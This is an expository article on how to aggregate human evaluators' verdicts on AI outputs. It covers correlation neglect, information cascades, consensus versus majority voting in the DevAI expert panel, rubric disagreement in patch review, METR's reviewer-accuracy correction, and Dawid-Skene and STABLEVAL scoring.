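The researchers' explanation is that people ask for a second opinion when they doubt the AI, and that peers who mostly agree with it rarely talk anyone out of a correct answer. The first claim has weak support, since these 31 people asked about 51% of the AI's wrong predictions and 47% of its correct ones. The comparison was also exploratory, and matching people on age, education and similar traits can't rule out that those who ask are more careful to begin with. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%). The averages imply that under-reliance hardly changed among those who asked, so most of the rise in their group probably came from people who never saw a second opinion. Asking for a second opinion may well be better than being shown one, but this experiment provides little evidence for that.

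Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) later tested larger panels in *More Isn't Always Better*. They asked 260 people to predict strangers' incomes, reoffending or speed-dating choices. Participants recorded their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right on 70% of cases, and then answered again. Final answers were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but the difference on reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

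Participants were much more likely to adopt the advisers' answer when it was unanimous. On the income task with three advisers, participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the advisers' correct one 90% of the time when all three agreed and 46% of the time when they split. Participants who started with the correct answer kept it only 21% of the time against three wrong advisers, compared with 60% against two. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with AI help. The AI systems led teams to abandon a correct answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the systems agreed on a wrong one.

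### Opinions that share a source

Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so three of them in agreement were worth less than three independent advisers would have been. Economists call the failure to allow for this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out what it costs someone who combines their own impression of a quantity with an AI's estimate:

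expected squared error = 1/T + 2λτ/T²

Here τ is the precision of the AI's estimate (one divided by the variance of its error), T is the total precision of everything the person combines, and λ measures how much the AI repeats the person's errors. The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources were independent. The second is the error added by counting shared evidence twice.

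Suppose the AI's estimate is the person's own impression plus as much random noise as that impression already contains. The estimate adds no information, but someone who treats it as independent will give it a third of the weight, which raises their expected squared error by 11%. They would do better if they distrusted the AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) likewise finds that too little trust protects people from weak, redundant advice.

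Psychologists have used urns, fish and quiz statements to test whether people neglect correlation, because these let them control exactly who has seen what. Participants in the three sets of experiments described next were not asked to judge an AI system.

In *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) told 123 people about a bag filled from one of two urns. Five sixths of the balls in the red urn were red, and five sixths of those in the blue urn were blue. Three informants said the bag had been filled from the red urn, but the participant then drew a blue ball. In one condition, the informants had each seen a different ball and had not spoken to one another. In another, they had seen different balls but heard one another's answers. In a third, they had all seen the same ball.

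Three informants each name the red urn, but the participant has drawn a blue ball. If informants always name the likelier urn, Bayes' rule gives odds of 25 to 1 for the red urn when they are independent. The odds are 5 to 1 when the informants heard one another, because the third would have agreed with the first two whatever she drew. The odds are even when all three saw the same ball, because the participant's blue ball cancels it. Participants sided with the informants less when the three had shared a ball, but not significantly less when the informants had heard one another.

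A second experiment, with 401 people in the analysis, gave the same result. It also included a version in which informants who shared a ball whispered their answers along a line, and only the last spoke aloud. Participants found this single speaker less convincing than three speakers who had shared a ball, although both groups of informants had seen the same amount of evidence. Hearing the extra speakers adds only a little information if informants sometimes misreport what they see.

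In the third experiment, 124 people heard two informants agree and a third dissent. Each urn now held one special ball that identified it for certain. Someone who contradicts two people she has just heard has probably drawn that ball, so her dissent should carry a lot of weight. Participants gave the majority less weight when the informants had heard one another. People can therefore reason about who influenced whom, at least when the situation makes the influence obvious.

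In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) found that most people don't correct for hearsay in a longer task. Participants had to work out whether they were on a planet with mostly red fish or mostly blue fish. Over ten rounds they occasionally caught a fish and saw the current opinions of two other players. The researchers then checked which of two models better predicted each person's answers, one that took the other players' opinions at face value or one that corrected for hearsay.

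In the first experiment, with 146 people and two simulated players, the face-value model fitted 48% of participants best and the corrected model 24%. Both models allowed for people's tendency to repeat their previous answer. When participants knew that one player could see the other's opinions, only 34% chose the red planet, which the evidence favoured. In the second experiment, 126 people played in groups of three. Among the 21 who received opinions from two linked players, the face-value model fitted 62% best and the corrected model 10%.

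The two sets of results are compatible. Fränken and colleagues also found that knowing about the link moved the average answer in the right direction, but a minority of participants accounted for the shift. Whalen and colleagues compared averages, and the same average can result from a few people making a large correction or everyone making a small one.

Taking opinions at face value did not always make players less accurate. In the third experiment, 129 people played without knowing who could see whom. In one condition, the participants on average favoured the right planet, while the corrected model favoured the wrong one because it assumed that the other players were also correcting for hearsay.

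When people see only a vote count, they seem to attend to the proportion rather than the margin. In three online experiments published in 2024, psychologists told 886 American adults how a game-show jury had voted on a statement and asked how likely the statement was to be true. Adding one to the number of jurors who said "true" and dividing by the size of the jury plus two predicted the answers well. On 18 splits chosen to separate the rival rules, this rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the average answers, compared with −0.08 for a rule that used the margin.

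The proportion rule gives a 93% chance that the statement is true after a 12–0 vote and a 51% chance after a 507–493 vote, which reverses List's ranking of the two juries. If jurors are independent and their accuracy is known, people who follow the rule ignore much of the evidence in a large vote. The rule does less harm when jurors share their mistakes, because the extra votes then add little evidence.

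### How a sequence of verdicts goes wrong

Suppose evaluators judge the same answer one after another, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews what happens in such sequences. An information cascade begins when the earlier verdicts are such strong evidence that the next evaluator's best verdict is the same whatever their own impression of the answer.

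Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and each evaluator forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. When the evidence is evenly balanced, evaluators go with their own impression.

The first evaluator reports what she thinks. The second knows her verdict and has his own impression. If the two match, he repeats her verdict. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced, so he follows his own impression. Either way, his verdict reveals what he privately thought.

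If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third evaluator is in the same position as the first. If both are approvals, the third evaluator approves even if her own impression is unfavourable, because it is outnumbered two to one. The fourth evaluator realises that she would have approved either way, so he learns nothing from her verdict. That leaves him in the same position she was in, so he approves too, as does everyone after him.

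If each evaluator alone is right 70% of the time, the first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Either result starts a cascade. If the two disagree, the process starts again with the next two. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%, however many evaluators follow. A sequence of a hundred evaluators is thus about as reliable as an independent majority vote of five, which is wrong 16.3% of the time.

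Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. Others can then infer less from the second verdict, and with the same 70% accuracy, 24.7% of cascades would be wrong.

The evaluators in this example reason soundly and don't want to conform, but they see only one another's verdicts, not the impressions behind them. A reader who treats ten approvals in a row as independent would calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1 that the answer is good. The correct odds are 5.4 to 1, because only the first two approvals contain any evidence. Whalen and colleagues' participants mostly failed to allow for this kind of dependence.

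A shortage of split votes is one warning sign that evaluators have influenced one another. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* simulated 14 independent advisers who were each right 70% of the time, and at least two votes fell on each side for about 95% of items. In the cascade illustration, 14 evaluators would split that way on only 18% of items.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that after two approvals, one evaluator reports an unfavourable impression instead of just a verdict. The next evaluator who privately dislikes the answer now has two impressions on each side, so she rejects it, and verdicts become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if all the evaluators could see one another's impressions, the group would eventually settle on the correct choice.

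### When evaluators keep averaging

Many evaluators who discuss a score move towards one another's opinions. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described this as repeated averaging. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to, using the same weights every time. The group converges on a single number if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

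The number the group settles on is a weighted average of the evaluators' initial opinions. The weights depend on who listens to whom, and can differ greatly from the quality of each person's evidence. If everyone hears everyone else and weights all opinions equally, the group reaches the simple average in one round, which is the best result when the evaluators are equally skilled and independent.

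Now suppose that a lead reviewer and nine other evaluators estimate what share of a system's answers are good. The lead weights all ten estimates equally. Each of the others talks only to the lead, and weights the lead's estimate and their own equally. The lead starts at 50% and the others at 80%.

After one round, the lead's estimate is 77%, the simple average of the ten starting opinions. The other nine have moved to 65%, because each gave the lead's 50% as much weight as their own estimate. In the next round the lead averages again and falls to 66%, because the others' estimates now include the lead's own first opinion. The group eventually settles at 69%. The lead's starting opinion has a weight of 36% in that result and each of the others has 7%, although all ten evaluators may be equally good. If their errors are independent, the effective number of evaluators is 5.8 instead of 10.

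The evaluators wrongly treat each round as new evidence. They would do better to stop after the first round and adopt the lead's 77%.

### What lasting disagreement can mean

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule on their own private evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's resulting probabilities for the event. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Ideal reasoners who met these conditions would not need to average their probabilities, because they would already agree.

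The theorem doesn't require anyone to disclose evidence. If one evaluator puts the chance that an answer is correct at 80% and hears a colleague say 30%, the lower estimate is a sign that the colleague has noticed something. The evaluator adjusts, the colleague learns from the size of the adjustment, and they continue. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this exchange ends in agreement if there are finitely many possibilities.

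Exchanging verdicts may not lead evaluators to the right answer, though. Suppose an AI system does a calculation in two halves, with an independent 50% chance of flipping the sign in each. The final result is right if it flipped neither sign or both. One evaluator checks the first half and another checks the second. Each still gives the result a 50% chance of being right, so they agree at once and neither has a reason to change their verdict. If they told each other what they had found, they would know for certain whether the result was right.

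If two evaluators keep disagreeing, therefore, one of Aumann's conditions has failed. The simplest possibility is that they had different priors. If one initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being good and the other gives it 5%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 takes them to 80% and 17%. Asking each evaluator for a probability before they read the answer would reveal the difference.

The evaluators may also be applying different standards. The theorem is about a single event, but if one evaluator asks whether a medical answer is accurate and another asks whether it is safe to give to a frightened patient, they are judging different events. They could share all their evidence and still be right to give different verdicts. A written standard that both have to apply will either end this kind of disagreement or show that they disagree about the standard itself.

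Disagreement is easier to resolve when it comes from evidence the evaluators haven't shared. For example, one may have run the program while the other only read it, and neither mentioned this. A pass or fail verdict also hides how confident each evaluator is. Evaluators who give a program a 45% and a 55% chance of being correct appear to disagree, while evaluators at 55% and 99% appear to agree. Sharing their probabilities and reasons should bring evaluators closer together if they have no other reason to disagree.

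Finally, one evaluator may doubt the other's competence. Someone who thinks a colleague is guessing will give the colleague's verdict a likelihood ratio of 1 and won't revise their own judgment. Such disagreement can sustain itself because, as Pescetelli and Yeung found, people without an answer key tend to judge others by how often those others agree with them. Each dispute then reduces the trust that would help settle the next one. The best way to resolve this is to test both evaluators on items with known answers.

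### Recording verdicts before discussion

Agreement after a discussion is just as ambiguous. One evaluator may have shown the others a mistake, or the group may have deferred to its most senior member. Only verdicts from before the discussion can distinguish these cases, so each evaluator should record one, preferably with a probability and a reason, before seeing anyone else's.

Participants in Lu and colleagues' experiments never gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the over-reliance figures include mistakes that people would have made on their own. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but nobody can tell which individual answers the advice changed. Tsuchiya and Baba could identify those changes because their participants answered twice.

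Some annotation projects already have evaluators make their first judgements independently. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, three people labelled 125 exchanges without seeing one another's judgements. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) recorded their own labels before seeing a language model's, to avoid anchoring on its answers. Neither project tested whether its precaution made the labels more accurate.

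Evaluators can record separate verdicts and then discuss them, as the three experts who graded coding agents for the DevAI benchmark did. Analysts should calculate agreement coefficients from the verdicts recorded before discussion, since the later ones partly measure how persuasive the evaluators were. The earlier verdicts can also be more accurate. If 21 evaluators like those in the cascade illustration write down their impressions separately and take a majority vote, they are wrong 2.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% if they judge in sequence.

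## Three experts grading the same coding agents

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recorded three experts' verdicts on the same AI-written code before and after the experts discussed them. We can use their figures to compare a majority vote with a consensus reached by argument, and to check roughly whether the experts erred independently.

The experts graded code written for DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI-development tasks, such as building a program that recognises emotions in speech. Zhuge and colleagues divided the tasks into 365 requirements, such as saving the program's accuracy in a particular file, and intended each to be clearly met or unmet. They gave every task to three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), which use a language model to write and run programs with little supervision. Each agent had 30 minutes per task.

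All three agents ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and are long outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The evaluators' behaviour is more relevant today, because researchers still use the same procedure. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people separately labelled each attempt by an agent that operates a phone. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

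The DevAI evaluators were three of the paper's authors, identified only as 38bb, 231a and cn9o, each with more than five years' experience in AI research and development. After agreeing on some basic standards, they judged every agent's work separately, which took 58 hours in total. They then argued over their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The meetings lasted 9.5 hours, or 28.5 hours of expert time. They concluded that GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements, OpenHands 42.9% and MetaGPT 22.1%. These figures count a requirement as met even if the agent failed an earlier one that it depended on.

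### From separate verdicts to a consensus

Before the discussion, pairs of experts disagreed on about 10% to 30% of requirements. The table shows how often each expert's first verdict, and the majority verdict of the three, matched the eventual consensus.

| First verdicts that matched the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38bb | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| 231a | 92.07% | 87.43% | 89.07% |
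| cn9o | 83.33% | 76.23% | 78.15% |
| Majority of the three | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

For all three agents, the majority vote came closer to the consensus than any single expert did. The figures for MetaGPT look better partly because it failed so often. Someone who marked every requirement as unmet without looking would have matched the consensus on 78% of MetaGPT's requirements, but only 55% of GPT-Pilot's.

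Zhuge and colleagues trusted unanimous verdicts and used the meetings to discuss the others. If the experts never overturned a unanimous verdict, the table also shows how often they split. For GPT-Pilot, the three experts' verdicts differed from the consensus 33, 46 and 87 times, or 166 times in all. The majority verdict differed from it 22 times, and each time two experts were wrong, which accounts for 44 of the 166 errors. In the other 122 cases, one expert was wrong alone. The experts therefore split on 144 requirements, or 39%. The same calculation gives 99 splits for MetaGPT and 136 for OpenHands.

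That makes 379 splits in 9.5 hours of meetings, or about a minute and a half each. Many must have been easy to settle, perhaps because one expert could point to a file that another had overlooked. In 61 of the splits (16%), the lone dissenter won over the other two.

Those 61 reversals could affect whether GPT-Pilot or OpenHands looks better. GPT-Pilot leads by only seven requirements under the consensus, and the majority and the consensus differ on 22 requirements for GPT-Pilot and 21 for OpenHands. MetaGPT comes last whichever of the two is used.

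### Did the experts err independently?

For the moment, treat the consensus as correct. Each expert then has an error rate for each agent, and if the errors were independent, those rates would determine how often the majority is wrong. On GPT-Pilot, the error rates are 9.02% for 38bb, 12.57% for 231a and 23.77% for cn9o. The majority is wrong whenever at least two experts are, and independence implies these probabilities:

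- 38bb and 231a both wrong: 0.0902 × 0.1257 = 1.13%
- 38bb and cn9o both wrong: 0.0902 × 0.2377 = 2.14%
- 231a and cn9o both wrong: 0.1257 × 0.2377 = 2.99%

These add up to 6.26%, but the sum counts three times the cases where all three are wrong. Subtracting 0.54%, which is twice the probability of those cases, gives 5.7%. The majority actually missed the consensus on 6.0%.

For OpenHands, the calculation gives 5.2%, compared with 5.7% observed. For MetaGPT, it gives 2.9%, compared with 4.9%. The majority missed 22 requirements for GPT-Pilot (21 expected if errors were independent), 21 for OpenHands (19 expected) and 18 for MetaGPT (11 expected). Chance could easily explain the first two differences. It is a less likely explanation for the third, but a count with an expected value of 11 often varies by three or four, so the MetaGPT result is only moderate evidence that the errors were correlated.

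MetaGPT's excess may reflect a mixture of easy and hard verdicts rather than experts influencing one another. The agent saved an average of only 0.42 code files per task, so many requirements were plainly unmet and easy to judge. If the experts made no mistakes on 40% of MetaGPT's requirements and erred independently on the rest, the majority would be wrong on 4.7% overall, close to the observed 4.9%.

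### What the consensus can't show

This test can't detect the most worrying kind of dependence, errors that all three experts share, because the consensus came from the same three people. Suppose they had all overlooked the same kind of bug in 18 more of GPT-Pilot's requirements. Since they agreed, nobody would have raised those requirements in the meetings, and every figure in the table would be the same. But the majority would have been wrong on 40 requirements, or 11% instead of 6%.

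The consensus may also reflect who argued best. Expert 38bb matched it most often for every agent, which could mean that 38bb was the most accurate of the three or the most persuasive. When one expert gives in because the other two outnumber them, the majority looks more accurate than it is.

People from outside the team can help with both problems. In the conference version of the paper, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ten master's and doctoral students judge OpenHands' work on seven randomly chosen tasks, with 42 requirements. The students' majority matched the consensus on 40 requirements (95.23%), and the original experts' majority matched it on 39 (92.85%). Zhuge and colleagues take this as a sign that larger panels do better, but the difference is only one requirement.

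The students' majority vote matched the experts' majority vote on 97.67% of requirements, differing on only one. After discussion, the experts had overturned their own majority vote on three of the 42 requirements, so the students' majority agreed with the overturned vote on two of those three.

If each student had been right about 86% of the time, as the experts were on average for OpenHands, and their errors had been independent, ten students would tie or reach a wrong majority on less than 1% of requirements. Two out of 42 is a small number, but it suggests that the students and the experts' original majority either made the same mistakes or read those requirements in the same way. Zhuge and colleagues rechecked the disagreements and concluded that the consensus was right. If so, the three experts found something through discussion that a vote among ten students had missed. The recheck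 would have been more convincing if it had been done by an outsider who ran the code, rather than by the team that had produced the consensus.

### Missed evidence and unclear requirements

Zhuge and colleagues give two explanations for the experts' disagreements. Sometimes an expert missed important evidence, such as an error message in a long log. In other cases, a requirement was ambiguous and the experts interpreted it differently. Discussion can resolve disagreements caused by missed evidence, because whoever saw the error message can show it to the others. When a requirement is ambiguous, there may be no evidence that settles its meaning, in which case the group can only agree on a convention.

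The notes the experts wrote after the first round show both kinds of disagreement. Expert 38bb ran the code where possible and approved it only if it worked. Expert cn9o judged the code by reading it without running it, so the two could easily have disagreed about a program that looked right but crashed. Expert 38bb came closest to the consensus, as one would expect if evidence persuaded the experts during the discussion.

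The notes also describe personal rules, such as expert cn9o's practice of rejecting code that pointed to a placeholder instead of real data. cn9o remarked that GPT-Pilot did this a lot, and GPT-Pilot is also the agent on which cn9o was furthest from the consensus. The figures imply that on at least 65 of GPT-Pilot's requirements, the other two experts outvoted cn9o and the consensus after discussion still went against cn9o. If the placeholder rule was behind many of these, one difference of opinion appears in the table as dozens of separate errors.

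One requirement in the benchmark is that settings such as the learning rate be "tuned" in a particular file. An AI judge the team was testing accepted an agent's work because the file set values for these settings. The experts' consensus was that the program should adjust the values itself, and the paper lists the case as a failure by the AI judge. The experts' reading may well be the better one, but they had to decide what "tuned" means, and another panel could have decided otherwise.

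A later Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), measured how much of the disagreement between code reviewers comes from their standards. Three of its authors judged the same 52 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for five bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug. Before judging, each rater wrote a rubric for what a valid fix to each bug required. With these personal rubrics, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two evaluators, was only 0.31.

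The raters then judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric. Their agreement with their own earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49, hardly better than their earlier agreement with one another. When two raters used the same rubric, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. Finally, the three raters studied their disagreements, wrote a shared set of rubrics and gave them to three new people, whose agreement on the same patches was 0.66. This is good evidence that differences between the rubrics caused much of the disagreement, although the study covered only five bugs and the raters wrote the shared rubrics with the benefit of hindsight. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were more accurate, since a mistake in a shared rubric could lead everyone to the same wrong answer.

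Shared rubrics did not end disagreement. In the main part of the study, three raters judged 115 patches for 48 bugs and were unanimous on 81. Shi and colleagues sorted the other 34 by cause:

| Cause of the disagreement | Patches |
|---|---|
| A rater overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
| Raters differed over unnecessary changes to the code | 9 |
| The rubric was unclear or incomplete | 8 |
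| Raters differed over whether the code worked | 2 |

Half of these disagreements (the 15 oversights and the two disputes about working code) had an answer that someone could point to or test. The other half were about what counts as a valid patch. Shi and colleagues propose a rule that patches with unnecessary changes, of which there were nine, are always invalid. This rule would make future raters more consistent, but it is a choice about how strict to be.

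### Discussion or a larger panel?

Zhuge and colleagues recommend that small panels discuss their judgments, because a majority vote of three experts was still wrong on about 5% of requirements. They accept that a larger panel could vote instead, and cite advice to use more than five people, but consider this too expensive. The 5% is a weak argument for discussion because they measured it against the consensus reached in discussion, which has no errors by that standard.

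The argument based on time is also weaker than it looks. The first round took each expert about 19 hours, so the 28.5 hours spent on discussion would have been enough for one and a half more experts. The realistic alternative to three experts who confer is four or five who only vote. On GPT-Pilot, the experts' average error rate was 15%. If errors were independent and everyone had that error rate, a majority vote of three would be wrong 6.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 2.7%, so adding two voters would remove more than half of the majority's errors.

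But the jury theorem assumes that voters are right more often than wrong, which may not be true if a bug appears only when the program runs and most evaluators only read the code. An evaluator who has run the program would then be outvoted, but can correct the others in a discussion. There is therefore a strong case for discussion when some evaluators have missed evidence, provided they have all recorded their own verdicts first.

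A larger panel is more useful for judgements that no single piece of evidence settles, such as whether code is easy to read. Discussing these judgements may just spread the most confident person's taste. For *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three developers compared 100 pairs of patches that had all passed the available tests, and chose the patch in each pair that was easier to review and understand. The researchers used the majority's preference and left out pairs where the result was a tie or there was no majority.

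Leaving out contested cases can make an AI judge look more accurate than it is, because those cases are often the hard ones. Shi and colleagues found that one judge matched their human consensus on 87% of the patches where the raters had been unanimous, but on 78% of all patches.

Neither method helps much when evaluators barely share a standard. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had two raters label the evidence that someone had checked each of 25 pull requests (code changes submitted for review). The raters' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.154. Dautovi and Wu still settled on a final set of labels, but concluded that it could not reliably establish how accurate their automated tool was.

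The DevAI team could have combined the two approaches with little extra work. The experts needed to discuss only the requirements they disagreed on, and outsiders could have run the code for a random sample of those they agreed on. If 100 such checks found no mistakes, the error rate among unanimous verdicts would probably be below 3%.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

Sometimes each output gets only one reviewer, so there is no disagreement to measure. One example is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of whether AI-written patches that pass a benchmark's tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches for real issues in three open-source projects. The patches were written by AI models released between mid-2024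 and late 2025. No two maintainers reviewed the same patch.

To measure the reviewers' inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 unlabeled human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. Before the correction, the pass rate on the benchmark's automated tests was on average 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Afterwards the gap was 24 points, so roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still have failed review.

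METR's correction is Rogan and Gladen's formula with f, the share of bad patches that reviewers accept, set to zero. Re-reviewing good patches gives an estimate of s, the share of good patches accepted, but not of f. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected score in the example would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. To estimate f, METR would have needed patches known to be bad, perhaps with bugs planted in them.

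The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches. If so, they would accept a smaller share of good patches that were new to them, and the correction would be too small.

It is also unclear whether every rejection of an old patch was a mistake. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, and a project's standards can change over time. They also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and the old human patches averaged about 90%. Many of the rejections were therefore probably about how polished a patch has to be, rather than whether it worked. METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, counting any patch rated above 80% as a pass,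 and found about the same gap between the tests and the maintainers.

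## Ranking AI systems when the evaluators' error rates are unknown

METR had patches that the projects had already accepted, so it could estimate how often its reviewers rejected good ones. Most evaluations have only several people's verdicts on the outputs of several AI systems, and nobody knows which verdicts are right. A statistical method from 1979 estimates the evaluators' error rates from the verdicts alone, and researchers now use versions of it to score and rank AI systems.

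### Estimating the labels and the errors together

Dawid and Skene (1979) wrote *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* with patient records in mind, where entries contain errors and the truth may be unavailable. Their model gives each item an unobserved true label and each evaluator a table of error rates, which lists how often the evaluator gives each verdict for each possible true label. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the table reduces to s and f, the shares of good and bad answers that the evaluator approves. The model assumes that evaluators' verdicts on an item are independent given its true label.

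Dawid and Skene's method estimates the true labels and the evaluators' error rates together. It starts with a guess at the labels and estimates each evaluator's error rates by counting their errors against that guess. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probable labels from those error rates, and repeats the two calculations until the estimates stop changing.

As an illustration, suppose evaluators A, B and C all judge the same 20 answers.

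| A | B | C | Answers | Majority verdict | Chance of being good after one round | Chance after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 5 | good | 99% | 99% |
| pass | pass | fail | 2 | good | 90% | 95% |
| pass | fail | pass | 2 | good | 90% | 95% |
| fail | pass | pass | 1 | good | 64% | 28% |
| pass | fail | fail | 1 | bad | 36% | 72% |
| fail | pass | fail | 2 | bad | 10% | 5% |
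| fail | fail | pass | 2 | bad | 10% | 5% |
| fail | fail | fail | 5 | bad | 1% | 1% |

The majority verdict is the first guess, so ten answers start as good and ten as bad. Evaluator A approved nine of the ten good answers and one of the ten bad ones, which gives s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. B and C each approved eight of the good answers and two of the bad ones, so their values are s = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

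To complete the first round, we treat the labels as unknown again and apply Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. An approval from A multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 9, and an approval from B or C multiplies them by 4. Rejections divide the odds by the same numbers. For the answer that only A rejected, the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 9, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 64%.

In the second round, this answer counts as 0.64 of a good answer and 0.36 of a bad one when we recalculate the error rates. Its chance of being good drops to 55%, then to 51% and 48% in the next two rounds, and eventually settles at 28%. By then, A's estimated accuracy is 95%, and B's and C's are each 72%. A agrees with each of the others on 14 answers, but B and C agree on only 12. If everyone errs independently, the person the others agree with most is probably the most accurate.

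With little data, the method can produce extreme estimates. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that it often estimates an error rate as exactly 0 or 1, as happened in Dawid and Skene's own paper. If A had approved none of the ten bad answers, f would be 0, and the method would then treat any answer A approved as certainly good, however many others rejected it.

### Giving partial credit for uncertain answers

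Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the same model to score AI systems. They add a few imaginary observations to each error table to prevent rates of exactly 0 or 1, and they allow for several levels of correctness. Their main change is to the last step. Instead of giving each answer its most probable label, they calculate its posterior expected credit:

credit = sum over levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

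Suppose an incorrect answer gets a credit of 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1. An answer with a 20% chance of being incorrect, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 50% chance of being correct has an expected credit of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. A system's score is the average expected credit of its answers.

In the 20-answer illustration, the answer that only A rejected earns a full point under majority vote and 0.28 under STABLEVAL. The difference is clearest in near-ties. Between the third and fourth rounds, this answer's most probable label switched from good to bad, while its expected credit moved only from 0.51 to 0.48. Replacing one evaluator can have the same effect on a close vote.

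Bonagiri and colleagues want rankings that don't depend on which evaluators were on the panel. They measure stability by ranking the systems again with a random subset of the evaluators and comparing the result with the full panel's ranking. They prove that majority vote is less than perfectly stable whenever a single vote decides an item, and that STABLEVAL approaches perfect stability as the number of items grows, if its assumptions hold and no two systems tie.

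This comparison is uneven, because the first result concerns a finite test and the second an unlimited one. With unlimited pass-or-fail items, majority vote would also rank the systems correctly if every evaluator were better than chance and treated all systems alike. A stable ranking can also be inaccurate. For example, ranking the systems alphabetically would give the same order every time, regardless of their quality.

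### How STABLEVAL performed

Bonagiri and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the true quality of each system. They compared STABLEVAL with majority vote and with a version of Dawid–Skene that gives each answer its most probable label. These are the results when they varied the share of adversarial evaluators, who work against the task:

| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
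|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a system's score, no adversaries | 4.5 points | 3.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Typical error, 40% adversaries | 9.2 points | 5.9 points | 7.4 points |
| Pairs of systems in the right order, no adversaries | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Pairs in the right order, 40% adversaries | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The typical errors are square roots of the mean squared errors that the paper reports. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every setting. The paper's figures show a higher error for STABLEVAL than for majority vote in six of the 24 settings, although the text describes STABLEVAL's error as consistently lower. In one of those six settings, each answer had only three labels, which is a common number in practice, and the typical error was 7.6 points for STABLEVAL, 6.9 for majority vote and 6.0 for Dawid–Skene.

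Part of the reason STABLEVAL does worse than Dawid–Skene is probably that it starts every answer from the same probability, the average across all systems. When an answer has few verdicts, this pulls each system's score toward that average. Suppose three evaluators each approve 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and every answer starts at 50%. A system with 90% good answers then gets an average expected credit of 76%, compared with 82% under majority vote. A system with 70% good answers gets 63%, compared with 66%. Expected credit describes each doubtful answer better, but here it shrinks the 20-point gap between the systems to 13 points, while a majority vote shrinks it to 16.

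The order of the systems was much harder to disturb. Even with 40% adversaries, majority vote put 98.8% of pairs in the right order. Six systems make 15 pairs, so this is about one wrong pair in every five or six runs. Evaluator error shrinks the measured gaps between systems, but here it rarely reversed them. When the systems were close in quality, majority vote ordered 96.9% of pairs correctly, and both other methods ordered 97.6% correctly. A more complicated method may therefore add little for someone who only wants to find the best of several very different systems.

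Modelling error rates helped less when some answers were hard, meaning that all evaluators made more mistakes on them. With no hard answers, the typical error was 1.9 points for Dawid–Skene and 3.3 for majority vote. When a fifth of the answers were hard, it was 3.9 points for Dawid–Skene and 5.1 for majority vote. Evaluators tend to make mistakes on the same hard answers, so their errors are correlated, which Dawid–Skene doesn't allow for.

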